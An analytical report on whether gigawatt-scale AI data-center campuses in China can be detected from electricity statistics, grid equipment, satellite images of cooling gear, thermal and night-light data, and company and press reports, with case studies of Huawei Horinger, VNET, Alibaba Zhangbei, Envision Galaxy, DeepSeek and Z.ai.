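Much of the new transmission is more simply explained by curtailment, the waste of wind and solar power that the grid can't absorb, than by AI. In the first eleven months of 2025, Tibet, Gansu and Qinghai lost more than 10% of their potential wind and solar power this way, according to Yicai Global's *China’s State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years*. State Grid gives curtailment as a reason for building more lines.

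The absence of a new plant is equally weak evidence against a campus, because a campus can connect without new generation if the grid has a gigawatt of spare capacity.

### How much spare capacity China has

Published estimates of China's spare capacity all far exceed a gigawatt, but they measure different things. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, puts the national reserve margin at at least 80 to 100% (Roytburg 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*). That would mean China has about twice the capacity it needs to meet peak load.

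State Grid's figures give an even larger margin on paper. Its area had 3,040 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025 and a peak load of 1,235 GW, a margin of 146%. But 1,460 GW of this capacity was wind and solar, which operators can't count on at the peak. The remaining 1,580 GW was only 28% above the peak. If a tenth of it were unavailable because of repairs or low rivers, the surplus over the peak would be about 190 GW. Fishman's figure is believable as a measure of installed capacity, but it greatly overstates the power available at the worst hour of the year.

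The consultancy Rhodium Group gives a larger estimate for 2030. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China will have enough electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour or less for 280 GW of data centers. That electricity would come largely from coal plants, most of which run well under half the time. The Huawei system examined in the paper needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so the paper estimates that the 280 GW would provide as much computing as 110 GW of Nvidia-equipped data centers.

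Goujon and colleagues extrapolate from recent construction and subtract the expected growth in other demand, so their estimate depends on both trends continuing. At a load factor of 80%, 280 GW of data centers would use about 1,960 TWh a year, or 19% of China's consumption in 2025. Coal plants could produce much of that by running for more hours, but many of their idle hours come when demand is low, and data centers also need power on the hottest evenings. The estimate is good evidence that electricity won't be the main limit on Chinese AI nationally, but the specific number of gigawatts is much less reliable.

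None of these estimates applies to a particular city. The China Electricity Council expected an overall balance but tight supply in some regions in the summer of 2026, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. An engineer at a State Grid research institute told Zhao and colleagues that grid operators have difficulty supplying enough power at a given moment, rather than enough energy over a year. A gigawatt campus could therefore need a new substation without needing a new power plant, so substations are the better evidence.

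### Other loads of the same size

Several industries also need about a gigawatt at one site or in one industrial park. The table rounds electricity use per tonne and uses plant sizes that bring each load close to or above a gigawatt. For comparison, a one-gigawatt campus draws about 0.8 GW on average.

| Product | Tonnes a year | MWh per tonne | TWh a year | Average GW | What is on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
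| Aluminum | 1,000,000 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | Parallel halls up to a kilometer or more long, alumina silos |
| Polysilicon, for solar panels | 150,000 | 55 | 8.3 | 0.9 | Distillation columns, chemical tanks, pipework |
| Ferroalloys | 2,000,000 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | Dozens of furnaces, ore and coke piles, smoke |
| Hydrogen from water | 150,000 | 52 | 7.8 | 0.9 | Electrolyzer halls, gas tanks, often an ammonia plant |
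| Calcium carbide, a coal chemical | 2,500,000 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 0.9 | Furnaces, lime kilns, coke piles |

Aluminum smelters are the biggest of these loads and probably the easiest to recognize. China makes roughly 45 million tonnes of aluminum a year. At 13.5 MWh a tonne, that takes about 69 GW of constant power, equivalent to 45 smelters of the size in the table. New smelters are fairly rare, because the government caps the industry's total capacity and a new smelter usually replaces an old one somewhere else.

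Ferroalloy and carbide furnaces in the same park often belong to several companies, so a large substation there may have no single gigawatt customer. Plants that turn coal into fuel or plastics can be as large as a smelter, but they get most of their energy from the coal and often have their own generators, so they may need much less grid power than their size suggests. A polysilicon plant that restarts after a period of low prices can add most of a gigawatt of load with no new construction.

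Hydrogen plants are the hardest to tell from an AI campus by grid equipment alone, because they may also stand in a desert beside new wind and solar farms, with a dedicated line, batteries and a large substation. Their gas tanks and pipelines distinguish them, as does their load if the operator runs the electrolyzers mainly when the wind blows or the sun shines.

### Substations, redundant feeds and batteries

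A large substation with no heavy industry beside it is stronger evidence of an AI campus than a new power plant is, because few other users could need it. The lines into a site also limit how much power it can draw. As a rough guide, a 110 kV circuit carries about 100 MW, a 220 kV circuit a few hundred megawatts, and a 500 kV circuit a gigawatt or more. A site with only two 110 kV circuits can't draw enough grid power for a gigawatt campus.

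Redundant feeds are lines from separate substations that keep the site running if one of them fails. They help distinguish a campus from warehouses or ordinary factories, but smelters need them too, because the metal in their cells solidifies within hours of a power cut.

Batteries may be a slightly better clue. AI servers' power draw can change within a millisecond, and Zhao and colleagues report that a gigawatt-scale center could have sudden swings of 10 MW. Batteries can smooth these swings and bridge short interruptions. But State Grid's area already had about 100 GW of newer types of storage, mostly batteries, by the end of 2025, so a battery yard is useful evidence mainly when it is inside the campus fence or connected to the campus's own substation.

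A new substation can serve a cluster of data centers that draws well under a gigawatt, as happened in Gui'an, the development zone in Guizhou province. Zhao and colleagues report that the local grid company had to build a 500 kV substation there to double the area's capacity, which they attribute to demand from computing. An analyst who saw the substation and large halls with no smelter nearby would be right to suspect data centers, but wrong to infer a gigawatt campus, because Gui'an's data centers together drew an average of only 0.46 GW over ten months.

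A substation may also have no customer yet. *以光明之笔 谱满意之章* in China Energy News reports that Jiangsu's grid company extends its network to the edge of a plot before a project arrives, and has done so in every industrial park of provincial rank or above. Even a finished computing center may use little of its connection. Zhao and colleagues report that some reach 80% utilization immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20% for years. Transformers show how much power a site could draw, but to estimate its actual use an analyst needs other evidence, such as working cooling equipment.

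### Direct green-power connections

Direct green-power connections, which are dedicated lines from wind or solar plants to a single user, are the nearest thing to a visible link between a power plant and a campus. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 names these connections as a way to supply computing, and that the previous plan did not mention them. Zhao and colleagues report that new data centers in the eight national hubs must also get more than 80% of their power from green sources.

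The planning commission and the National Energy Administration set the basic rules in a notice of May 2025. The user may stay connected to the public grid or operate separately from it. If it stays connected, the user must consume at least 60% of what its wind and solar plants could generate in a year. That power must cover at least 30% of the user's consumption, rising to 35% by 2030. The notice generally limits these connections to 220 kV, or 330 kV in regions that use that voltage. It also requires meters at the boundary with the public grid and on the power generated inside the project.

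These rules affect some electricity statistics more than others. Suppose a campus uses 7 TWh a year and gets 30% of it, or 2.1 TWh, through a direct connection. The grid company's sales figures would include only the other 4.9 TWh. Total electricity consumption, which covers power that users generate themselves, should still include all 7 TWh if the operator reports its meter readings. Because of the meters, that total can include power that would be missing if it came from an unmetered private plant.

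A direct connection also makes the campus's demand on the grid vary with the wind and sun. The campus might take almost nothing on a sunny, windy day and nearly a gigawatt on a still night. An analyst looking for a flat load in the grid company's records would miss it. A campus that operated separately from the grid wouldn't appear in those records, but it would need a lot of storage. Supplying 0.8 GW through 14 hours without wind or sun would take about 11 gigawatt-hours of batteries.

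The plants behind a large direct connection would be easy to see. If solar panels run for the equivalent of 1,500 full hours a year and wind turbines for 2,300, supplying 7 TWh a year, half from each, would take 2.3 GW of solar and 1.5 GW of wind. The panels alone would cover about 45 square kilometers. But China added 315 GW of solar in 2025, enough for more than 130 solar farms of that size, so the analyst would also have to find the dedicated line connecting the plants to the campus.

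Existing projects are much smaller. Centrin Data's site in Ulanqab gets an average of only 97 MW from its own wind and solar plants, based on the yearly figure from Zhao and colleagues. Investors have also mistaken an ordinary power project for a computing project. When Datang International opened a 500 MW solar plant at a cloud computing hub in Zhongwei, Ningxia, they treated it as China's first large direct power supply for computing, and Datang's share price more than doubled in a month. The company then explained that it had invested only in the generation and had no combined power and computing project in operation.

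### Whether western sites are easier to see

Ma finds China's largest data-center clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the most wasted wind and solar power. A campus should be easier to notice in a thinly populated area, but these regions also have China's largest energy bases, where new substations and power lines are common.

Electricity use mostly supports the first view. Zhao and colleagues report that computing in Datong, a coal city in northern China, used over 6 TWh in 2025, or 26.2% of the local load, which implies a city total of about 23 TWh. A new gigawatt campus would add 7 TWh a year, three times the typical forecast error if that error is 10% of the total. In Shanghai, the same campus would add barely more than the forecast error.

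A gigawatt campus in a region that exports electricity might not need new power plants. The northwestern grid sent 411 TWh to other regions in 2025, according to the solar news site Solarbe, and a gigawatt campus would use 1.7% of that. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang each exported over 100 TWh net, Ding and colleagues report. The plants and lines behind these exports would exist without the campus, which could take power that would otherwise have gone east. It could also use power that is now wasted. Experts interviewed by 苏南 (2026), in *新能源行业的收益逻辑和经济性正在重塑*, expect renewable capacity generally to exceed local peak load during 2026 to 2030, with solar farms regularly wasting power at midday. The campus would need another source at night, but in a region with large coal plants, existing ones might be enough.

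An 8 GW UHV line to Shandong starts in Qingyang, the Gansu prefecture where a single gigawatt campus would raise electricity use by half or more. State Grid describes the line as the outlet for a large base of wind, solar, coal and storage. A new campus in Qingyang would stand out in accurate figures for local consumption, but an analyst who had only pictures of the new power plants and lines would have no reason to suspect one, because exports to Shandong would explain all of that construction.

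## What satellite images can show

Satellite images of a campus are much better evidence than images of the power lines that lead to it. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from its outdoor cooling equipment. Finding the site is harder than estimating its power, and so far analysts have mostly relied on news reports to do it.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

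Epoch AI uses three features together to distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. From above, cooling units look like rectangles with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of boxes along the side. The third feature is a substation, which should be close by. In the United States it is typically an open gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China a rectangular building often encloses it, so only the outgoing cables are visible. This makes it harder to estimate the substation's capacity and use it to check the figure from the cooling equipment.

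To estimate power, Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units, and measures features such as the number of fans on each unit, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. A statistical model, which it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, turns those features into the amount of heat one unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

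facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Peak PUE compares capacities rather than a year's energy use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

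One building at Google's data center in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion. Assuming a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the building would have about 191 MW of IT power and need about 230 MW of total power.

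The model's estimates are rarely that accurate. Going by manufacturers' specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for IT power, such as one from a chip count, the model's estimates were 77 to 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures, so its more cautious error range, a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates, is the better guide. Most of the sites Epoch AI could check are presumably American, and the error may be larger for Chinese equipment.

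Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, so the error was easy to suspect. At a campus whose buildings the analyst knew less well, the same mistake could inflate the estimate by a gigawatt and go unnoticed.

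Counting cooling fans requires images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which analysts usually have to buy. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs.

### Three campuses in northern China

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best documented of the three. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its IT power at 170 MW and projects 351 MW in early 2028. Builders began clearing land for three zones on October 8, 2023. The West and South zones later got the dense cooling typical of AI servers, but the North Zone didn't, so the estimate excludes it. Building 1, with 42 MW, was running by June 11, 2025. Building 4 followed by May 12, 2026, and Building 5 by August 18, 2026, which brought the total to 170 MW.

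A building can be finished but not yet running, and these dates depend on small details in the images. Satellites typically record each color a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI found such smears on some of the fans at all three buildings. On March 5, 2026, it also saw what looked like condensed water vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers. It saw none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing, so it concluded that Building 4 wasn't yet running at full capacity. By May 12, some of Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

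Spinning fans are good evidence that a building is removing heat but poor evidence of how much, because they can also spin on a half-empty building. To estimate how much of each building's capacity is in use, Epoch AI multiplies that capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus.

This explains why the same buildings have two published figures. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. Taking 76% of that gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI projects in its database once a fourth building opens around the end of 2026.

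Two outside figures provide a check on the 286 MW. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio*, a press account of the study, gives the capacity of the substation as 304 MW and of the backup generators as 230 MW. If the site can take at most 304 MW from the grid, it could support 253 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 and only 217 MW at 1.4. The generators are a weaker check, since they don't always cover a site's full load. Both figures suggest that 286 MW is somewhat high, and both are far below a gigawatt.

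Official computing figures are at least compatible with the estimate. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports about 150,000 P of capacity in the whole Horinger New Area. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, which would be a little over half of the area's total.

VNET, a Chinese data-center company, has a larger campus in Ulanqab, possibly for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives it 221 MW of IT power and projects 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. The evidence that it is running is weaker than at Horinger, because Epoch AI's timeline includes no sighting of turning fans or water vapor. Land clearing began in March 2024, and images show when each building's structure was finished. Epoch AI assumes that installing equipment then takes three months and that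 the building runs from then on. By this method, Building 1 opened in July 2025, Buildings 2 and 5 in November and Building 4 in December. If VNET's customer had trouble getting enough chips, as many Chinese developers do, a finished building could stay mostly empty for much longer than three months.

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has about 169 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. By September 2025, Buildings 1 to 3 appeared to have a full set of new chillers, which cool the water or air for the servers, and power lines ran to a large substation. In an image from December 23, only some of the chillers on Buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings. A working chiller blows out warm air that melts the snow, so Epoch AI concluded that only some were on. The 169 MW figure assumes that Buildings 4 to 6 were ready by January 3, 2026, less than two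 weeks after the last image.

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has two and a half times as much computing capacity. This is because it thinks Huawei uses its own Ascend chips at Horinger, while Alibaba uses the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at Zhangbei. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so if Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with Ascends instead, the images would look the same and the estimate for Zhangbei would be far too low.

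### Whether images have confirmed a gigawatt campus

None of the three campuses is close to a gigawatt. Facility power in the table is IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.4, the higher of Epoch AI's two default values.

| Campus | IT power, MW | 80% range, MW | Facility power, MW | Projected facility power, MW | Latest sharp image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 121–238 | 238 | 491 (early 2028) | August 2026 |
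| VNET Bayin | 221 | 158–309 | 309 | 980 (late 2027) | May 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 121–237 | 237 | 237 | December 2025 |

None of the three needs more than about 440 MW, even if Epoch AI has underestimated them all by the full factor of 1.4 and every rack at Horinger is in use.

The rest of Epoch AI's database doesn't include an operating gigawatt campus in China either. It now lists 99 sites, and the five with the most IT power are all in the United States, led by Colossus 2 in Memphis with 1,246 MW. The fifth has 636 MW, so every Chinese site on the list has less than that. Even with 50% added for cooling and other overhead, the top of Epoch AI's range, each Chinese site would total less than 954 MW.

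This could change soon. If all nine buildings in the main part of VNET's campus open on schedule, it will need about 980 MW, though the true figure is roughly equally likely to be above or below a gigawatt. Another candidate is Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab that the green-energy company Envision is building for two internet companies. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports a plan for 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, which would also mean about a gigawatt of facility power.

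Galaxy shows why dated images are useful. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported in August that the campus, with a planned capacity of 2 GW, was complete and in operation. Analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis visited in September. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a finished first phase of 120 MW and a busy construction site for the rest. An analyst who couldn't visit could have learned as much from one sharp satellite image taken on a clear day.

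Images are less useful for deciding where one campus ends and the next begins. Epoch AI treats buildings as a single data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart. But the zone around Galaxy has 22 data-center projects, as Tan and colleagues report, and the Horinger New Area has 62 at various stages, according to El Español. An analyst who added up all the cooling equipment in such a district might well get a gigawatt even if no single campus there was that large. Reporters on the street can read company names on the fronts of buildings, which usually aren't legible in satellite images. Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume* relays a CNN report from Ulanqab, where buildings display the names of Huawei, the video company Kuaishou and VNET.

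The electricity figures for Ulanqab help estimate how much the images leave out. If VNET's four buildings run at 70% of capacity, they draw about 216 MW, just under a quarter of the 0.92 GW that the city's data centers averaged in the first half of 2026. The other 0.7 GW went to sites that this timeline doesn't cover.

### Testing company claims against images

Once a site's location is public, an outsider can use satellite images to check what its owner announces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for two sites, one under construction and one running. It compares ordinary daylight images with company announcements, permits and utility statements.

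The site under construction was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before was consistent with this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026, a date much more consistent with the images.

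The other site was xAI's original Colossus in Memphis. The study identified three substations in the images. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one of them, and the study inferred about the same for another because it looked the same size. The utility's later statements were consistent with this. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. Photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines in 2025, when xAI had permits for only 15. A satellite image from that October showed 12.

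The results are useful, but both sites were well documented before the study began. The author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the agreement between the two methods isn't an independent test. The study doesn't measure how often an analyst would miss a data center or mistake something else for one.

The Federation of American Scientists is fairly pessimistic about finding unknown sites, because data halls can be too generic to recognize, cooling equipment varies between companies and countries, and a nearby substation may serve another customer. It also finds images better for tracking construction than operation, because little on the ground changes after a site opens. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI computing, objected more broadly in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to extract from images. The Federation accepts that nobody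 can see the chips, but defends images as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. That seems right for Horinger, where images provided a believable power figure and dates for three buildings, but the type of chip had to come from other sources.

Satellite images taken before the roof goes on may show how the builders plan to arrange the racks inside, because the foundations are still visible. An analyst who finds the site after it is complete can use this evidence only if an image was taken at that stage.

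### Finding a campus that nobody has reported

Epoch AI's analysts usually start a search by reading news reports, company announcements, social media and other people's databases. For example, they read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They then searched images of the county by eye, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta campus in Ohio.

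This method misses more than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI compared the computing capacity of its sites with that of all the AI chips companies have sold, and calculated that its sites cover 46%. In September 2026, when it had 86 sites, it put its coverage at 44%. Adding 13 more sites has raised that by only two points, probably because companies keep installing chips elsewhere.

If the missing sites use about as much power per unit of computing as the listed ones, the rest of the world's AI chips need about 18 GW of IT power. The 90% interval for Epoch AI's coverage gives a range of 4 to 37 GW. Even 4 GW would be enough for several gigawatt campuses, although much of the missing capacity is probably in sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention. The 46% coverage figure is a worldwide average for a list of mostly US sites, so it isn't the chance that Epoch AI has found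 any given campus in China. A large campus is easier to find than the average site, but a secret one wouldn't produce the announcements that a search normally starts from.

The alternative is to search the whole country without waiting for a tip. Researchers have already done this for wind and solar power. In 2026 a team from Peking University and DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute, published an inventory in *Nature* of 319,972 solar facilities and 91,609 wind turbines in 1,915 Chinese counties as of 2022. An AI model found them in 7.56 terabytes of high-resolution satellite images, so the amount of data isn't a serious obstacle.

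Cost need not prevent a nationwide search. The Federation of American Scientists lists commercial images starting at roughly $15 per square kilometer. At that price, imaging all 9.6 million square kilometers of China once would cost about $144 million. A cheaper search would use free Sentinel-2 images to find large new buildings, then buy high-resolution images of only those. A building 300 meters long and 100 meters wide covers about 300 Sentinel-2 pixels, so it is easy to detect, but a single chiller is smaller than one pixel. If the free images showed 2,000 candidates and each high-resolution image cost between $300 and $5,000, the purchased images would cost between $0.6 million and $10 million. A government with its own satellites might not have to buy any.

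Data centers are harder to recognize than solar farms. Solar panels must be exposed to the sky and repeat the same pattern over a large area, while a data hall is mostly plain roof, and the equipment that distinguishes it takes up a small part of the image. There are also far fewer data centers to train a model on. A model for solar farms can learn from many thousands of examples, but Epoch AI's whole list has 99 sites, most of them in the United States, where substations look different from China's. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual so far, partly because it would require so many training images.

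A model that missed 1% of China's solar farms would also still estimate their total capacity fairly accurately, but missing one gigawatt campus would be a serious error if China had only two. The search would have to be repeated often because data centers can be built quickly. VNET's first building took about 15 months from cleared land to its estimated opening, whereas the solar inventory appeared about four years after the year it describes.

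A gigawatt-scale campus is easier to find mainly because of its size. A campus with a facility power of one gigawatt has to remove about 850 MW of heat from its buildings. That would take about 28 cooling towers like Google's in Omaha, or more than 400 air-cooled chillers if each removes 2 MW. Few other places have so much cooling equipment, and most that do, such as power stations and chemical plants, also have chimneys, tanks or pipework that set them apart. A search for finished campuses of this size therefore looks feasible, but it probably won't work as well for 100 MW sites or for a campus with only its first building open.

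A data center with unusual cooling could still go unrecognized in satellite images. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter. Tom's Hardware reports that liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers at Galaxy share a single water loop, which removes the need for central chillers. The site must still release its heat, but a model trained to detect rows of chillers might miss the equipment that replaces them.

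### Heat, and light at night

A satellite that measures temperature could in principle detect the heat from a campus. One gigawatt spread over one square kilometer is 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as sunlight delivers at noon on a clear day. Over four square kilometers, it is 250 watts per square meter, still more than the sunlight northern China receives on average over day and night, a little under 200 watts per square meter.

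Most of this heat, however, goes into the air rather than the ground. Air-cooled equipment blows it upward, but thermal satellites generally measure wavelengths that pass through air easily, so they record the temperature of roofs, coils and fan housings rather than of the warm air above them. Evaporative cooling weakens the signal further, because the heat leaves as water vapor without making any surface much hotter. On a summer afternoon, a campus's wet cooling towers could be cooler than its parking lot. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so a campus that removed 0.8 GW of heat this way would evaporate about 29,000 tonnes of water a day.

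Ulanqab's data centers seem to use evaporation for only a small part of their cooling. According to El Español, they used 1.54 million cubic meters of water in 2025, which would have carried away about 1.0 TWh of heat if all of it had evaporated. They probably used around 5 TWh of electricity that year, based on their 2026 growth rate, so at least four-fifths of the heat must have left some other way, mostly as warm air. A thermal satellite should therefore be more likely to detect them than a campus full of cooling towers.

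Whether thermal imaging can show that a data center is running depends largely on resolution. The thermal sensors on the American Landsat satellites, whose images are free, have pixels 100 meters across. A row of chillers 100 meters long and 10 meters wide would fill a tenth of one pixel. If the row were 10°C warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would be only 1°C warmer, and roofs, asphalt and grass can easily differ by several degrees even where there are no servers. Replacing pasture with roofs can also warm a site, so a site that has become warmer isn't necessarily running.

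Commercial thermal sensors are now much sharper. The company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with thermal pixels as small as 3.5 meters, so the same row of chillers would be about three pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists expects that a sensor like this could pick up heat from data halls, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center starts operating, but a foreign analyst can't fly a drone over a secret site in China.

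Thermal images would probably be most useful for telling whether a finished building is running, which is the hardest thing to judge from ordinary pictures. At night, when the sun's effect has faded, an analyst could compare VNET's finished buildings with a neighboring building still under construction. The snow at Zhangbei allowed a cruder version of the same test. But the warmth of a row of chillers would be only a rough guide to how many megawatts the building used, because it also depends on wind, outside temperature and fan speed.

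Night-time light is a much poorer guide. It comes from floodlights and street lamps, which use a tiny fraction of a gigawatt, and data halls have few windows. The main public sensor, VIIRS, has pixels about 750 meters across, so a campus of two square kilometers would fill only three or four of them. A new bright spot in empty grassland is a reason to look more closely, but it may be brightest during construction and fade once the servers are on. The 22 projects in the zone around Galaxy had nearly 30,000 construction workers, according to a local report that Tan and colleagues cite, and the projects' lights would probably merge into one large patch.

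## What company, government and press reports can show

Satellite searches usually start from public reports, which in 2026 revealed three Chinese projects of about a gigawatt each. The AI developer DeepSeek plans one, Envision is building another, and the AI developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a third. Journalists learned of them from job advertisements, a press release, a list of approved projects and unnamed sources. No published account suggests that electricity data helped reveal any of them.

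### DeepSeek's planned campus

In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek might have used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain how the US government knew, according to *DeepSeek to expand computing power with new data center in China*.

In April DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. The staff would manage a data center from the start of the project through construction to operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*. Bloomberg reported the hiring, and Interconnect's *Why Is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab* points out that DeepSeek's own advertisement corroborated the report. A company has little reason to advertise such jobs unless it means to build, so the advertisement was good evidence of a site, but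 not of its size.

The 1 GW figure came from a Bloomberg report of July 30, which 凤凰网's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) describes in detail. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that DeepSeek wanted to add 1 GW in Ulanqab, with at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg also cited a third party's list of projects that local authorities had approved, which showed more than ten companies planning to build there. The strongest support for the figure comes from DeepSeek itself, which in another job advertisement mentioned building a gigawatt-scale data-center campus.

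DeepSeek's own campus could still be smaller than a gigawatt, because the company plans to rent capacity as well as build it, and the 1 GW may include both. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets on 160,000 Huawei Chips to Power AI Push* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 Huawei chips, mainly to run models rather than train them. Envision's plans for its own campus allow about 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At that rate, 160,000 chips would need 320 MW, about a third of a gigawatt.

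The job advertisements gave outsiders at least a year and a half of warning about this project. Electricity statistics could not have revealed it, because a campus uses almost no power before it opens.

### Envision's Galaxy campus

In a press release of August 6, Envision (2026) described its Galaxy campus as commissioned and "designed to scale to over 2GW". The release says the main building has a floor area of 120,000 square meters and could eventually hold one million chips, but not how much power was available on opening day. Soha's *Trung tâm dữ liệu AI lớn nhất thế giới*, a Vietnamese news report, pointed out this omission a month later.

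Other outlets, including Global Times, had already reported the plan as an achievement. *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (w.media, 2026) appeared the day after the release.

In September, SemiAnalysis found 120 MW, which is 6% of 2 GW. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which relays a satellite study by Al Jazeera, reports a first phase of about 200 MW, with delivery to customers only in late October. The two figures may be compatible. If the 120 MW is IT power, the whole site would need up to 168 MW at Epoch AI's usual ratios, and Envision may have finished more halls between September and late October.

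Some of the larger capacity figures seem to refer to different things. Edison says in *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate* that the 2 GW and 3 GW figures may refer to later stages or a larger area than the 800 MW planned for the end of 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, 3 GW is the total for all of Envision's data-center plans in Inner Mongolia.

Galaxy's power supply gives a rough check on how much of this Envision has committed to. Tom's Hardware reports that two wind farms with a combined capacity of 420 MW will supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, which need 240 MW. Wind farms in the area average 35 to 40% of their capacity, so these would produce 147 to 168 MW. That is 61 to 70% of what the first two phases need, but only 7 to 8% of what a 2 GW campus would need. Envision could take the rest of a 2 GW campus's electricity from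 the grid, but the wind farms fit a campus of about a quarter of a gigawatt.

### Z.ai's reported gigawatt

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is the hardest of the three cases to check because the location of its site is not public. On July 20 Bloomberg cited an unnamed source as saying that Z.ai had completed a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips and had begun to run part of it. *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, reports that neither the location nor the cost is public. Z.ai's shares rose 37% the next day, according to Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*. Shareholders would therefore have had a motive to pass on an exaggerated figure.

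News outlets disagree about how many chips the site has. SBS and Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* put the number at more than 10,000. If the site has 10,000 chips and each needs 2 kW, they draw 20 MW, or 2% of a gigawatt. But The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center* attributes that number to each of several other Z.ai clusters. If that is right, there is no public figure for the site. Simple facts can also change as outlets repeat them. For example, ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) puts DeepSeek's site northeast of Beijing, but Ulanqab is to the northwest.

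Bloomberg's report on DeepSeek, published ten days after its report on Z.ai, also gives reason to doubt that Z.ai has a gigawatt in operation. In 凤凰网's account, Z.ai is still building its 1 GW project, which would be far larger than anything a Chinese company has in operation. Most likely, Z.ai has finished the buildings but installed few of the chips.

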